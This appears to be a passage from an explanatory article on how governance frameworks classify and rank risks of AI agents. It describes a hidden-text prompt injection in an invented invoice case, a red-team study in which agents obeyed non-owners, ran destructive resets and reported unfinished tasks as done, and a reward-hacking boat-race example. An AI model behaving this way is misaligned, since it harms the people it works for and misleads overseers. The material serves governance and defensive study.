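# Governance frameworks for AI agents: how operational risks are identified, ranked and matched to oversight

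## What AI agents are and why their risks were listed separately

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions, often through other software, with limited human supervision. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon writes a reply, while an agent can search the airline sites, compare fares and buy the ticket. Companies now sell agents that operate web browsers, write and run code, or move records through office systems. Most of the organisations that run agents, and the governments that oversee those organisations, sort the risks into named groups such as malicious use, overreliance and delayed impacts. A governance framework for agents consists largely of a list of these groups and rules about who must do what for each one.

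A risk category is one of these groups, a named set of possible harms that a framework treats together. A risk register, the running list of dangers that an organisation keeps, usually has a column for categories and often lists a person responsible for each. The writers of an impact assessment, which an organisation prepares before it puts a system to use, go through the categories one at a time and ask what could happen and to whom. Auditors use them as a checklist. People who file incident reports label each incident with a category so that others can later count how often each kind occurs. A danger that fits no category can be missed at any of these stages without anyone deciding to ignore it.

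Organisations then rank the entries, usually by severity (how bad a harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). The governments that initiated the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, wanted institutions to be able to respond in proportion to both.

There is more than one sensible way to list the risks of AI agents. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people who write technical standards, has five groups for agentic systems, all of which describe the system: goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) starts its list from the people around the system and what changes for them when it no longer needs them at every step. The paper's definition of an agent helps explain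 why it lists these risks separately.

### Agency by degrees

AI agents have no agreed definition. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on agents and, lacking a consensus, described four characteristics of increasingly agentic systems. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper et al., 2025), a public catalogue of agent products, also had no agreed definition to use, so it borrowed four properties from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023). That paper treats agency as a matter of degree and draws no line between agents and other systems. The more a system has of each property, the more agency it has, particularly when it has several to a high degree.

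1. Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
2. Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
3. Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
4. Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts over a long horizon.

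Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies, takes notes and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and searches for papers itself. This saves the user the work of choosing which papers are relevant, but also takes away their control over that choice.

That loss is easiest to see on the first axis. Kolt's law article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, whether or how often it must report back, or whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents, so the agent's behaviour will settle these questions. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another who has different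 information and perhaps different incentives. Chan and colleagues (2023) drew on the same theory for their axes, with humans as the principal. As an example of how goal-directedness goes wrong, they described a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which left the course and circled forever because circling scored better than finishing.

Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, although people often use the words interchangeably. Many factory robots are autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator. The paper does not count them as agents because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product in front of them.

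In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues summarised the four axes in one sentence: a system has more agency the more it acts directly on the world to pursue long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to do so. By that measure a foundation model, the large general-purpose model that most current products are built on, is not an agent. It becomes part of one when someone adds scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory, planning routines and tool access that let the model pursue a goal over many steps. An organisation can therefore acquire an agent without buying one, because an employee who connects a model to the payroll system makes it more agentic.

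OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, appeared at about the same time and breaks "agenticness" into a different set of dimensions: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. The two schemes overlap a lot, but an unreliable agent can score differently on them. Independent execution measures how reliably a system achieves its goals with little supervision, so such an agent scores low. Directness of impact, in the other scheme, measures only whether a person stands between the action and the world. An unreliable agent with full access to a bank account therefore scores high on it, which is surely the right result for someone trying to find risks.

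Counting agents requires a cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), the second edition of the index, required products to make at least three tool calls on their own and have write access to a computer, among other criteria. It started with 95 candidates and included 30. The criteria still draw on the 2023 axes, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because Kevin Wei and Noam Kolt worked on both the index and *Visibility into AI Agents*.

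Some critics object that describing AI systems as agents excuses the people responsible for them. In 2023 Chan and colleagues discussed writers who call AI agency a myth that masks human decisions and human labour. They agreed with almost all of these criticisms but still used the word, to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They also argued that people who rule out agency in machines will not notice when they are giving up their own. Calling a system an agent does not remove human responsibility, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee, who is fully an agent, causes harm.

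### Who builds, who runs, who instructs

Keeping people responsible for AI agents requires specifying which people are responsible. Chan and colleagues distinguish three roles that appear in nearly all the governance literature. The developer builds the system, whether by training the model or building its scaffolding. The deployer operates the system and serves it to others. The user gives it instructions. One company can fill all three roles, or separate parties can fill them. For example, Microsoft deployed GPT-4, which OpenAI had developed, in its own products.

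An agent counts as deployed once it is in use, even if only the organisation that built it uses it. Chan and colleagues deliberately included internal use, with banks and cloud providers in mind. They focused on deployment because tests before release cannot show what users and deployers will do later, such as retraining the model, connecting it to new tools or arranging the calls to it so that it pursues goals more effectively. Two copies of the same underlying system can also present quite different risks because they can have different permissions and instructions.

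Shavit and colleagues use an example to show why the roles matter. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, the user could have withheld their credit card, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Because each of them could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others. The white paper proposes agreeing beforehand on what a prudent party in each role does.

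They also distinguish three ways things can go wrong. In a failure, the agent does its job wrongly or harmfully, as with the plane ticket. In an abuse, somebody uses an agent for a harmful purpose. In a vulnerability, an attacker co-opts or undermines someone else's agent. This last kind of attack is usually called hijacking, and its most common form is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Shavit and colleagues expected hijacking to be a significant challenge and stated that none of their practices covered it.

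### The five risks and the reasoning behind them

In 2024, Chan and colleagues treated agents separately from other AI systems mainly because agents can remove humans from the loop. A human is in the loop when a person has to act, or at least approve, before the system's output has any effect. Without that person, an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession, so serious effects may occur before anyone notices. The user's expertise also limits the result much less than when the user has to guide or carry out every step.

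Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, for instance by running malicious code that the model wrote. An agent, by contrast, can break into a website itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same argument about reliability, stating that agents pose heightened risks because their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

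Shavit and colleagues rightly list the completion of tasks beyond the user's skill among the benefits of agents. But a person who could not have done the task is also poorly placed to notice that the agent has done it wrong. Agents that help amateurs do more deliberate harm therefore also make it easier for well-meaning amateurs to miss accidental harm. The paper derives five risks from this reasoning.

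The first risk is malicious use. People already use AI for voice-cloning scams and fake news, and the worry is that capable agents could run the whole operation, including the parts that now take skill and time. The gravest risk the paper describes is that groups without scientific expertise might use agents to design biological or chemical weapons. That risk depends largely on agents becoming as good at research as human scientists.

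The second entry is overreliance and disempowerment. Overreliance means depending on an agent more than its reliability warrants. Users may turn to agents for high-stakes business with courts or banks because human alternatives, such as lawyers, have become slower and more expensive by comparison. The agent may then malfunction because of a design flaw or an attack, and stopping it may disrupt other processes that depend on it or put its user at a disadvantage to competitors who keep theirs running. Disempowerment is the same pattern across a society, where public services or infrastructure depend on agents and a few companies control access to those agents.

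The third entry covers delayed impacts, which appear long after the actions that caused them, and diffuse impacts, which are hard to observe in any single case and show up mainly in aggregate. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent whose ongoing goal is to hire the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens applications, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire, and later assesses how they perform. A bias in its choices could persist for years, partly because the agent also supplies the evidence on whether those choices were good. The worst effects might be visible only to someone comparing many companies.

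Multi-agent risks arise from interactions between agents and may not be present in any single agent. The paper cites as a precedent the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading algorithms entered a destabilising feedback loop. Agents that share a foundation model may also share its weaknesses, so one flaw could make them all fail at once. Competition could favour agents that behave worse.

Finally, sub-agents are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. Each can also malfunction or be attacked, and stopping the first agent may require stopping all of them. In 2024, the paper identified no method for determining when an agent had created one.

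The argument about the human in the loop fits some of these five risks better than others. It fits malicious use and overreliance closely, and the hiring agent well enough. It fits the flash crash less well, because the trouble came from how the algorithms reacted to one another, and a person watching any one of them might have seen nothing odd. The last two risks depend at least as much on the number and speed of the agents as on the absence of a human.

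"Visibility into AI Agents" sets out to highlight certain agent-specific risks "rather than provide an exhaustive taxonomy", and refers readers elsewhere for fuller lists. The paper argues for visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Each of the five risks it lists therefore leads to something that somebody would need to know, such as who the users are, how far people rely on agents, or how many sub-agents exist. The rest of the paper proposes identifiers, monitoring and logs to supply this information. The list is coherent as a set of reasons for wanting the information, but it was not meant as a system for classifying risks.

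OpenAI's white paper, by Shavit and colleagues, is organised differently. Most of it covers seven practices for developers, deployers and users, and a short section covers indirect impacts, the effects that come from many agents together and from society's reaction to them. The section lists four: races to adopt agents, displacement of workers, shifts in the balance between attack and defence, and correlated failures. Adoption races can cause overreliance, because firms under pressure adopt agents that work on average but fail in rare, important cases. Correlated failures resemble the shared weaknesses in Chan's multi-agent entry. If a company's loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, a few staff can handle the failures. But if a common flaw makes all the chatbots fail at once, the same staff face a hundred times the work, and the company could not easily have justified paying for more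 staff beforehand.

Much of this was still a prediction when the 2024 paper came out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since recorded a sharp increase in deployed agents during 2025, and it treats doubts about their reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. The information that the 2024 paper asked for has been slower to appear. Staufer and colleagues looked for public documentation on their 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields. They relied on published material and correspondence with the companies, so some of those developers may well run tests they haven't disclosed.

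### The invoice-paying agent

An invented case shows what happens when someone does use the five risks as a filing system.

A company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers. The agent reads each incoming invoice, checks it against the company's records and prepares a payment, and every afternoon a clerk approves the day's batch. In January a fraudster emails an invoice for £380 of "site maintenance". The file also contains instructions in white text on a white background, which a person would not see but the agent reads, to treat the sender as an approved supplier and skip the check against purchase orders. The agent adds the payment to the batch. The clerk used to open every payment, but the agent has not made a mistake in months, so the clerk now approves the batch with one click. The fraudster sends the same invoice every week. When an auditor questions the invoices a year later,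 the company has made 52 payments, totalling £19,760.

The fraudster's attack is hard to place among the five risks. He meant to do harm, but Chan and colleagues wrote the malicious use entry about people who use agents to cause harm, and he took over somebody else's agent. The 2024 list mentions attacks on agents under overreliance, as one reason an agent might malfunction, and under sub-agents, as one more thing that can go wrong with each extra agent. In Shavit and colleagues' terms, the event is clearly a vulnerability, a kind of problem their practices don't cover.

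The clerk's role makes this a case of overreliance. The clerk approved every payment, so on paper a human was in the loop the whole time. In practice the clerk approved payments out of habit and was no longer a real check, which a diagram of the process would not show. Shavit and colleagues raised this problem when they asked how to keep approvals from turning into a "rubber stamp". They observed that a user who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly and so thinks less about it.

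The impact is delayed because a year passes, and somewhat diffuse because no single payment of £380 looks strange, only the total. Two small changes to the story would cover the remaining entries. The agent could pass the supplier check to a sub-agent, which then reads the white text, or the fraudster could use his own agent to vary the wording each week until the payments go through.

The entries can overlap because they are based on different criteria. Malicious use is defined by intent, overreliance by how people depend on the agent, delay by time, and the last two entries by structure, meaning how many agents there are and how they connect. Each category is useful, but one incident can belong to several, just as a single road accident can involve both a drunk driver and a lorry and happen at night.

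Within the company, the security officer will probably report an attack, the head of accounts a lapse in checking, and the auditor a loss discovered late. If the register takes all three reports, the company appears to have had three incidents. If it takes only one, the label depends on who filed first, and next year's figures will show a problem with either fraudsters or clerks. Severity is also hard to rate. It is £380 for a single payment and £19,760 for the year, and the relevant sum is larger if many companies bought the same agent from the same deployer and the white text works on all of them. Likelihood is hard to rate because the loss required both the planted text and the unwatched batch, so anyone who rates one without considering the other will get the wrong number.

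Merging headings does not clearly solve this problem. A later security list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes human-agent trust exploitation, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes as abusing a user's trust to get unsafe approvals. That entry links the fraudster to the clerk but does not cover the year.

The overlap may be worth keeping, at least while people are still looking for risks and not yet counting them. Someone who checks the invoice agent against all five entries before switching it on will ask who might want to abuse it, who will stop checking it, how long a loss could stay hidden and what else it connects to. Each question would have revealed a different weakness in this company's arrangements. With a list that allowed only one answer per event, that person might have stopped at the first.

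## How risks are found and sorted into categories

Chan and colleagues identified their five risks by considering what changes when a person is no longer in the loop. Writers of most published lists instead merge older lists, consult specialists, collect incident reports, attack a test system to see what breaks or, more recently, have a language model write thousands of possible mishaps. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) similarly divides collections of AI risks according to whether researchers envisioned the risks, software generated them or they have already caused harm.

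The method used to identify risks determines which ones can be listed, and an organisation that borrows another's categories has no easy way to learn what is missing from them.

### Merging the lists that already exist

The largest collection of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several partner institutions. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) aims to fix the inconsistent use of terms across risk frameworks. In one framework, "privacy" means that a model might leak personal data from its training text, while in another it means freedom from government surveillance. Two organisations can therefore both report that they have dealt with privacy when they have addressed entirely different risks.

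In April 2024 the team searched academic databases and preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. This search, along with citation searches and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of them, stopped when software that learns from the screeners' choices indicated that few relevant documents remained, and kept 43. Experts have since recommended 122 more, of which 31 qualified. The March 2026 version of the paper therefore draws on 74 frameworks, which contain 1,725 risks. The nine frameworks added in the December 2025 edition brought about 200 new risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

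The team sorted the entries using two taxonomies, each made by revising an existing scheme until it could hold them. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were caused on purpose, and whether they arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts them by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" or "overreliance and unsafe use". About 87% of the entries fitted the domain taxonomy. The rest gave too little detail or did not describe a risk.

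Separating causes from harms removes some of the overlap in a list like Chan's. The fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice is classed as an intentional human cause after deployment. But his attack still fits at least three subdomains: security vulnerabilities, fraud, and overreliance, since the definition of overreliance mentions malicious actors who exploit trust. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap. The timing column distinguishes only between before and after deployment, so a loss that appears in a week gets the same code as one that appears in a year. Delayed impacts therefore have no category of their own in either scheme.

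A review of this kind shows which risks people have written about. On average, each framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of frameworks mention risks from interactions between agents. That figure probably reflects how new such agents are more than how dangerous they are. The repository has no information on how severe or likely each risk is. The team left out non-English frameworks and those for a single sector, such as a hospital's list of medication hazards. Nobody outside the team has yet tested whether two people would put the same new risk in the same category.

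### Asking experts

Of the 74 frameworks in the best-known literature review in the field, experts suggested 40, nine during the original search and 31 afterwards. This is understandable, since a keyword search run in 2024 could hardly find frameworks from 2025, but it makes a review and an expert panel less independent of each other than they seem.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to consult experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote and may then revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, and repeated rounds clear up disagreements that come from misreading a definition. The 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial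 Intelligence*, the panel included risk practitioners from banks and other large companies, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers.

The experts rated the repository's 24 subdomains for severity, who is vulnerable and who should act, so the study could rank these categories but not identify new ones. The scoring sheet listed ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy, none of which allowed for an AI system as the victim. For the subdomain on the welfare of AI systems, the experts were instructed to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, and the team left the item out of its main chart.

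The categories were also hard to separate. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what the system can do, regardless of who or what triggers it. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI which helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They also state that the ratings are beliefs, not measured frequencies. Panels like this bring together people who study AI or manage its risks, but seldom include workers such as the clerks who approve payments, who may know best which checks people have stopped making.

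### Recording what went wrong

Incident databases start from events. Their editors collect and label reports of harm involving AI, usually public ones. The result is a set of actual cases and a count of them.

Reported AI incidents rose 55% in a year, from 233 to a record 362, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, cited in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated* (Glassman, 2026). This increase cannot show that AI became 55% more harmful, because more people used AI and more people were probably watching for incidents. The figure also includes incidents that did not involve agents. Measuring how risky agents are would also require knowing how many tasks they carried out without incident, which no incident database records.

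The definition of an AI agent can determine whether an incident is recorded as an agent risk. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) presents a taxonomy of 37 risks involving the accounts, keys and credentials that agents use, based on documented incidents, regulation, surveys of practitioners and intelligence on attackers. It attributes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion, to "a single ungoverned automated agent". But the outage began with a faulty update to security software, which most definitions of an AI agent would exclude. Counting the outage as an agent incident would add a very large loss to a database's agent category.

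Incident databases have a more serious weakness. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) points out that they contain only harms that somebody observed, reported and made public. The company that paid a fraudster £380 a week didn't notice for a year. After the audit, it might tell its insurer and the police but not want its customers to know. Gradual harms are even less likely to be recorded, because when a team slowly stops questioning its software, there is no event for a reporter to write about.

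### Provoking failures on purpose

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers red-teamed a small group of agents over two weeks. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes eleven of the results as case studies.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other software. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public, and two used Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Each ran on an isolated virtual machine, where it could execute commands, and it could also send email, talk on the chat service Discord and rewrite its own operating instructions. Each had one human owner, and no one else had authority over it. The team first told the agents to email greetings to members of the lab, then invited those members to try to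 break them.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password. Ash did not disclose the password but did reveal that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset the whole email account on its machine, which it described as nuclear. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash ran the reset and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

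Other agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands, used computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices to one another. Several reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed that they had not.

The email reset is hard to place in any of Chan's categories. The researcher was testing rather than stealing, nobody had planted hidden instructions, and nobody was relying on Ash for anything important. Ash obeyed someone who had no right to give the order, and its response was far out of proportion to the request. Red-teaming is good at finding cases like this that no existing list covers. Shapira and colleagues chose the method for that reason, to find "unknown unknowns" before agents are in wide use.

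The researchers also say they set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. One example is enough to show that, but the eleven they report cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The set-up also made failures more likely, because the team gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security guidance, and removed the default limits on commands. Humans started most of the actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduling functions that would have let them work unprompted, so the study provides little evidence about how agents behave on their own.

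Two weeks is also too short for some problems to develop. A red team would probably have found the white text in the invoice quickly, but it would have missed the clerk's lapse in attention, which came only after months in which nothing went wrong.

### Generating scenarios from job descriptions

La Malfa and colleagues wanted a method that could identify harms nobody has reported yet. Their August 2026 study is the most systematic attempt so far to derive risk categories for agents at work. It shows what generated scenarios add and how easy it is to misread the resulting numbers.

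They began with O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations task by task, and used a subset of 2,078 tasks that people do on computers. The tasks cover 209 job roles in 20 industries. One, for an acute care nurse, is to diagnose conditions that could lead to rapid deterioration. The team then wrote a framework of the places where risk can arise, in three layers:

1. Technical capability covers the agents, their goals, their environment and the ways these interact. A quality-control agent might classify every item as defective because that maximises its detection score.
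2. Human interaction covers how workers deal with the agent and with each other. Clinical staff might feel pressure to follow an automated triage score against their own judgement.
3. Systemic impact covers consequences beyond a single task, such as trading agents that together amplify a false market signal.

Three experts reviewed the framework in interviews of about half an hour each. The team included the framework in a prompt and ran it for each task on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model wrote up to five scenarios per task, 8,356 in total, and labelled each with a severity (minimal, limited, high or critical) and a deployment mode. The mode is "augmentation" if the agent assists a worker and "automation" if it replaces the worker on that task.

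To check the scenarios, the team recruited 45 workers from ten of the job roles, drew ten scenarios at random for each role, and had every worker score the ten for their own job. On a five-point scale, the workers gave an average of 4.03 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. A second language model, Google's gemini-3-flash, scored all 8,356 scenarios and gave higher averages of 4.81 and 4.60. The team chose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the scenarios because models tend to score their own output higher. They then tested the judge by having gpt-4o re-score 370 scenarios. The two models rarely gave identical scores but almost always agreed on whether a scenario was plausible. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because gpt-4o comes from the same company as the model that wrote the scenarios.

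To build the categories, the team added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and the 11 failure cases from *Agents of Chaos* to the generated scenarios. They used gpt-4o-mini to match the generated scenarios to an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, while people matched the real cases. For scenarios that matched nothing, the team looked for recurring themes and made new headings. The result has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories in four groups: agent execution, human, organisational and societal risks.

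This table shows how La Malfa and colleagues' 8,356 generated scenarios fall into some of the categories.

| Category | Share of all scenarios | Rated high or critical | Agent assists a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 88% | 69% |
| Capability erosion | 21.3% | 21% | 97% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 60% | 17% |
| Financial losses | 5.8% | 70% | 9% |
| Physical risks | 5.6% | 91% | 32% |
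| Employment displacement | 1.0% | 93% | 1% |
| Societal functioning risks | 0.4% | 92% | 12% |

Erroneous actions occur when the agent misreads a situation, gives wrong advice or carries out a task wrongly. Most involve misinterpretation or bad recommendations, and only 57 scenarios involve outright fabrication. Capability erosion is the gradual loss of workers' skills and judgement. In four-fifths of its scenarios, people stop checking or questioning the agent's output. Together these two categories make up more than half of the corpus, and most of the scenarios still involve a person. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that deploying agents to assist workers is not inherently safe. Where agents replace workers, a larger share of scenarios involve losses for the organisation.

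### What the scenario figures can bear

The percentages show how often gpt-4o-mini wrote about each kind of risk in response to a particular prompt. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often these risks occur in real workplaces. The prompt told the model to consider human interaction as one of three layers, so it is no surprise that many scenarios concern people and agents misunderstanding each other. Even so, La Malfa and colleagues advise organisations to focus their assessments on the boundary between human and agent, because the most frequent and most severe risks cluster there. The percentages cannot establish that this advice is right, though it may well be.

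The severity labels have even less support. The workers scored each scenario on ten qualities, including plausibility, usefulness and originality, but not on severity or deployment mode. The claim that 88% of erroneous actions are "high" or "critical" therefore rests only on one small model's labels. The workers also scored just 100 different scenarios, ten for each of ten roles, or a little over 1% of the corpus.

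The 97% figure for capability erosion partly follows from the definitions. If "automation" means that no worker does the task, the model is unlikely to write about a worker who gets worse at it. A worker whose task is automated presumably loses the skill too, but a scenario about that worker is likely to be classified as employment displacement.

Societal risks are rare in the corpus for a similar reason. Each scenario began with one task in one job, and a nurse's duties, for example, do not include harms to democratic institutions or whole markets. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the 0.4% share of societal functioning risks to this starting point, and note that seven of the ten established frameworks they examined cover the subject fully. Starting from single tasks also limits coverage of diffuse impacts.

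Generated scenarios may also repeat what is already well known. The workers rated them moderately unusual, averaging 3.00 out of 5 for rarity, while the model judge gave them 1.28. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that the scenarios matched patterns in the judge's training text, and ask whether truly new risks are harder to find this way. If they are, the generator misses some of the same risks as the literature review, because it learned from much the same literature.

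A couple of hundred real incidents were enough to show the need for one of the 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, while none of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in it. Incidents also need no panel to judge whether they are plausible, and their severity can be measured by what was lost instead of by a label. But incident databases will almost never include people who have slowly stopped checking their software, whereas a scenario generator produced well over a thousand descriptions of them. It seems best to use scenarios to decide what to look for, and then to look where nobody files reports, for example by testing staff on cases in which the agent is wrong.

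### Whether the categories work in use

A complete list of risks can still be unhelpful to the people who have to use it to classify them. La Malfa and colleagues tested this with 26 workers in software, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each classified five scenarios under three schemes: the new taxonomy, the generative AI taxonomy it was developed from, and the MIT domain taxonomy.

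Under the MIT scheme, 52% of all classifications fell into a single domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That name covers nearly anything an agent gets wrong at work. A family doctor in the study, whose scenario involved a patient receiving the wrong medication, commented that the MIT scheme captured the technical failure but not the danger to the patient. A category that holds half the entries in a company's risk register gives no guidance on what to do. The domain has several subdomains, though, and counts at that level might be more even.

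Because so many scenarios fell into one catch-all category, the team left the MIT taxonomy out of its head-to-head comparison, reasoning that a catch-all makes a scheme look easier to use than it is. This is reasonable, but the team could only have arrived at it after seeing the results. On a seven-point scale for ease of use, the new taxonomy scored 5.75 and the generative AI taxonomy scored 5.46, a difference that is small by convention (Cohen's d = 0.20). The main test also treats the 130 ratings as independent although they came from 26 people, which tends to make a small difference look more certain than it is. Of the 130 comparisons, 46 were ties, and workers preferred the new scheme in 64% of the rest. Its success rate for classification was 97.7%, against 96.2% and 96.9% for the others, a difference of one or two scenarios. The study therefore supports only the claim that the new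 categories are somewhat more comfortable for workplace use.

The paper also compares its 15 categories with ten existing frameworks and finds that none fully covers operational or strategic failures. This comparison can only show what the other frameworks lack, because a category missing from the paper's own list never appears as a row in the table. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) make this point in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, so they also searched their own taxonomy for all twelve risk areas on a generative AI list from the US standards institute NIST. They found seven directly, four in part, and one, intellectual property, not at all.

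Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, based its risk categories on audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors. The July 2026 edition has ten categories and 70 subcategories. Eticas splits a risk in two if assessing it would take two different test methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. It also separates a risk from the ways it can occur. For example, leakage of personal data is one risk, but a model may repeat data that somebody typed earlier or recall it from training, and each mechanism needs its own test.

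Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4 to show the benefit of reporting each test condition separately. Researchers put email addresses into the model's input and measured how often it revealed them. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no examples of a model revealing addresses, 51% with one example and 84% with three. An average would have hidden how sharply the rate rose after a single example.

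They then mapped their categories onto 18 outside frameworks and found that few cover agents. They name four that do so directly, all from 2025 or later: a certification standard called AIUC-1, a profile from the Cloud Security Alliance, a list from OWASP and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. Their coverage chart also shows a close match with a fifth, though, a taxonomy drawn from government and company policies. The chart shows only a weak match with the EU's AI Act and none with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Their explanation is that binding rules take years to negotiate, while agents became a common product in roughly eighteen months.

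Eticas has a commercial interest in finding gaps because it sells audits, and its own staff did the mapping by hand. But the MIT review also suggests a gap, since only 7% of the frameworks it covers mention interactions between agents. Eticas has worked out its test method for five categories, but not for the agent category, where it reports pilot work. Overreliance and the loss of meaningful human control belong to a category it has not yet published. The public edition therefore has headings for an agent's use of tools and for failures between agents, but none for problems such as a clerk approving a whole batch with one click.

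## How the main frameworks divide the risks

Between December 2025 and September 2026, five groups published frameworks that set out the risks of AI agents and what to do about them. The groups were a Singaporean regulator, a non-profit security project, six government cyber agencies, a Chinese standards committee and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. None of the frameworks is legally binding. They describe many of the same mishaps but sort them under mostly different headings, because each was written for readers with a different job.

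### Outcomes and duties

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. The country's digital minister launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, as her ministry announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. It has four dimensions, which are things for an organisation to do and not kinds of harm:

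1. Assess and bound the risks upfront, by choosing suitable tasks and limiting what the agent can reach.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable, by settling who is responsible for what and where a person must approve.
3. Implement technical controls and processes, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards.
4. Enable end-user responsibility, by telling users what the agent can do and training them to supervise it.

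A separate list covers five harmful outcomes. Erroneous actions are mistakes such as booking an appointment on the wrong date. Unauthorised actions exceed the agent's permissions, for instance when it skips a required approval. The other three are biased or unfair actions, such as a slanted choice of supplier; data breaches; and disruption to connected systems, such as deleting a live product's code.

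Sorting risks by outcome lets people record a harm before they establish its cause. An incident counts as a data breach whether an attacker tricked the agent or the agent failed to recognise a customer's details as sensitive. IMDA classifies causes separately, by the part of the agent where they arise. It regards most of the underlying risks as familiar from ordinary software and language models, but they can appear in new places in an agent. For example, an agent can misread a request when it plans, call a tool that doesn't exist, or connect to an untrusted server that copies the user's data.

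Another list covers conditions that make the harms worse. Agents act too fast for people to catch every mistake, and an early error can grow. If a supply chain agent invents an inventory figure, later steps may order far too much stock. Version 1.5 added risks from groups of agents. A customer service agent might offer refunds that a revenue protection agent blocks, or a company might create so many agents that nobody manages them all, which IMDA calls agent sprawl. IMDA takes no position on how far such groups create new kinds of risk, because researchers are still studying the question.

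The Berkeley profile, published in February 2026, also starts from the work of managing risk. It builds on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides that work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A NIST profile adapts these functions to a particular use, in this case systems that plan over several steps, act on outside systems and have less human oversight. An organisation that already follows the NIST framework can therefore add agents to its existing procedures.

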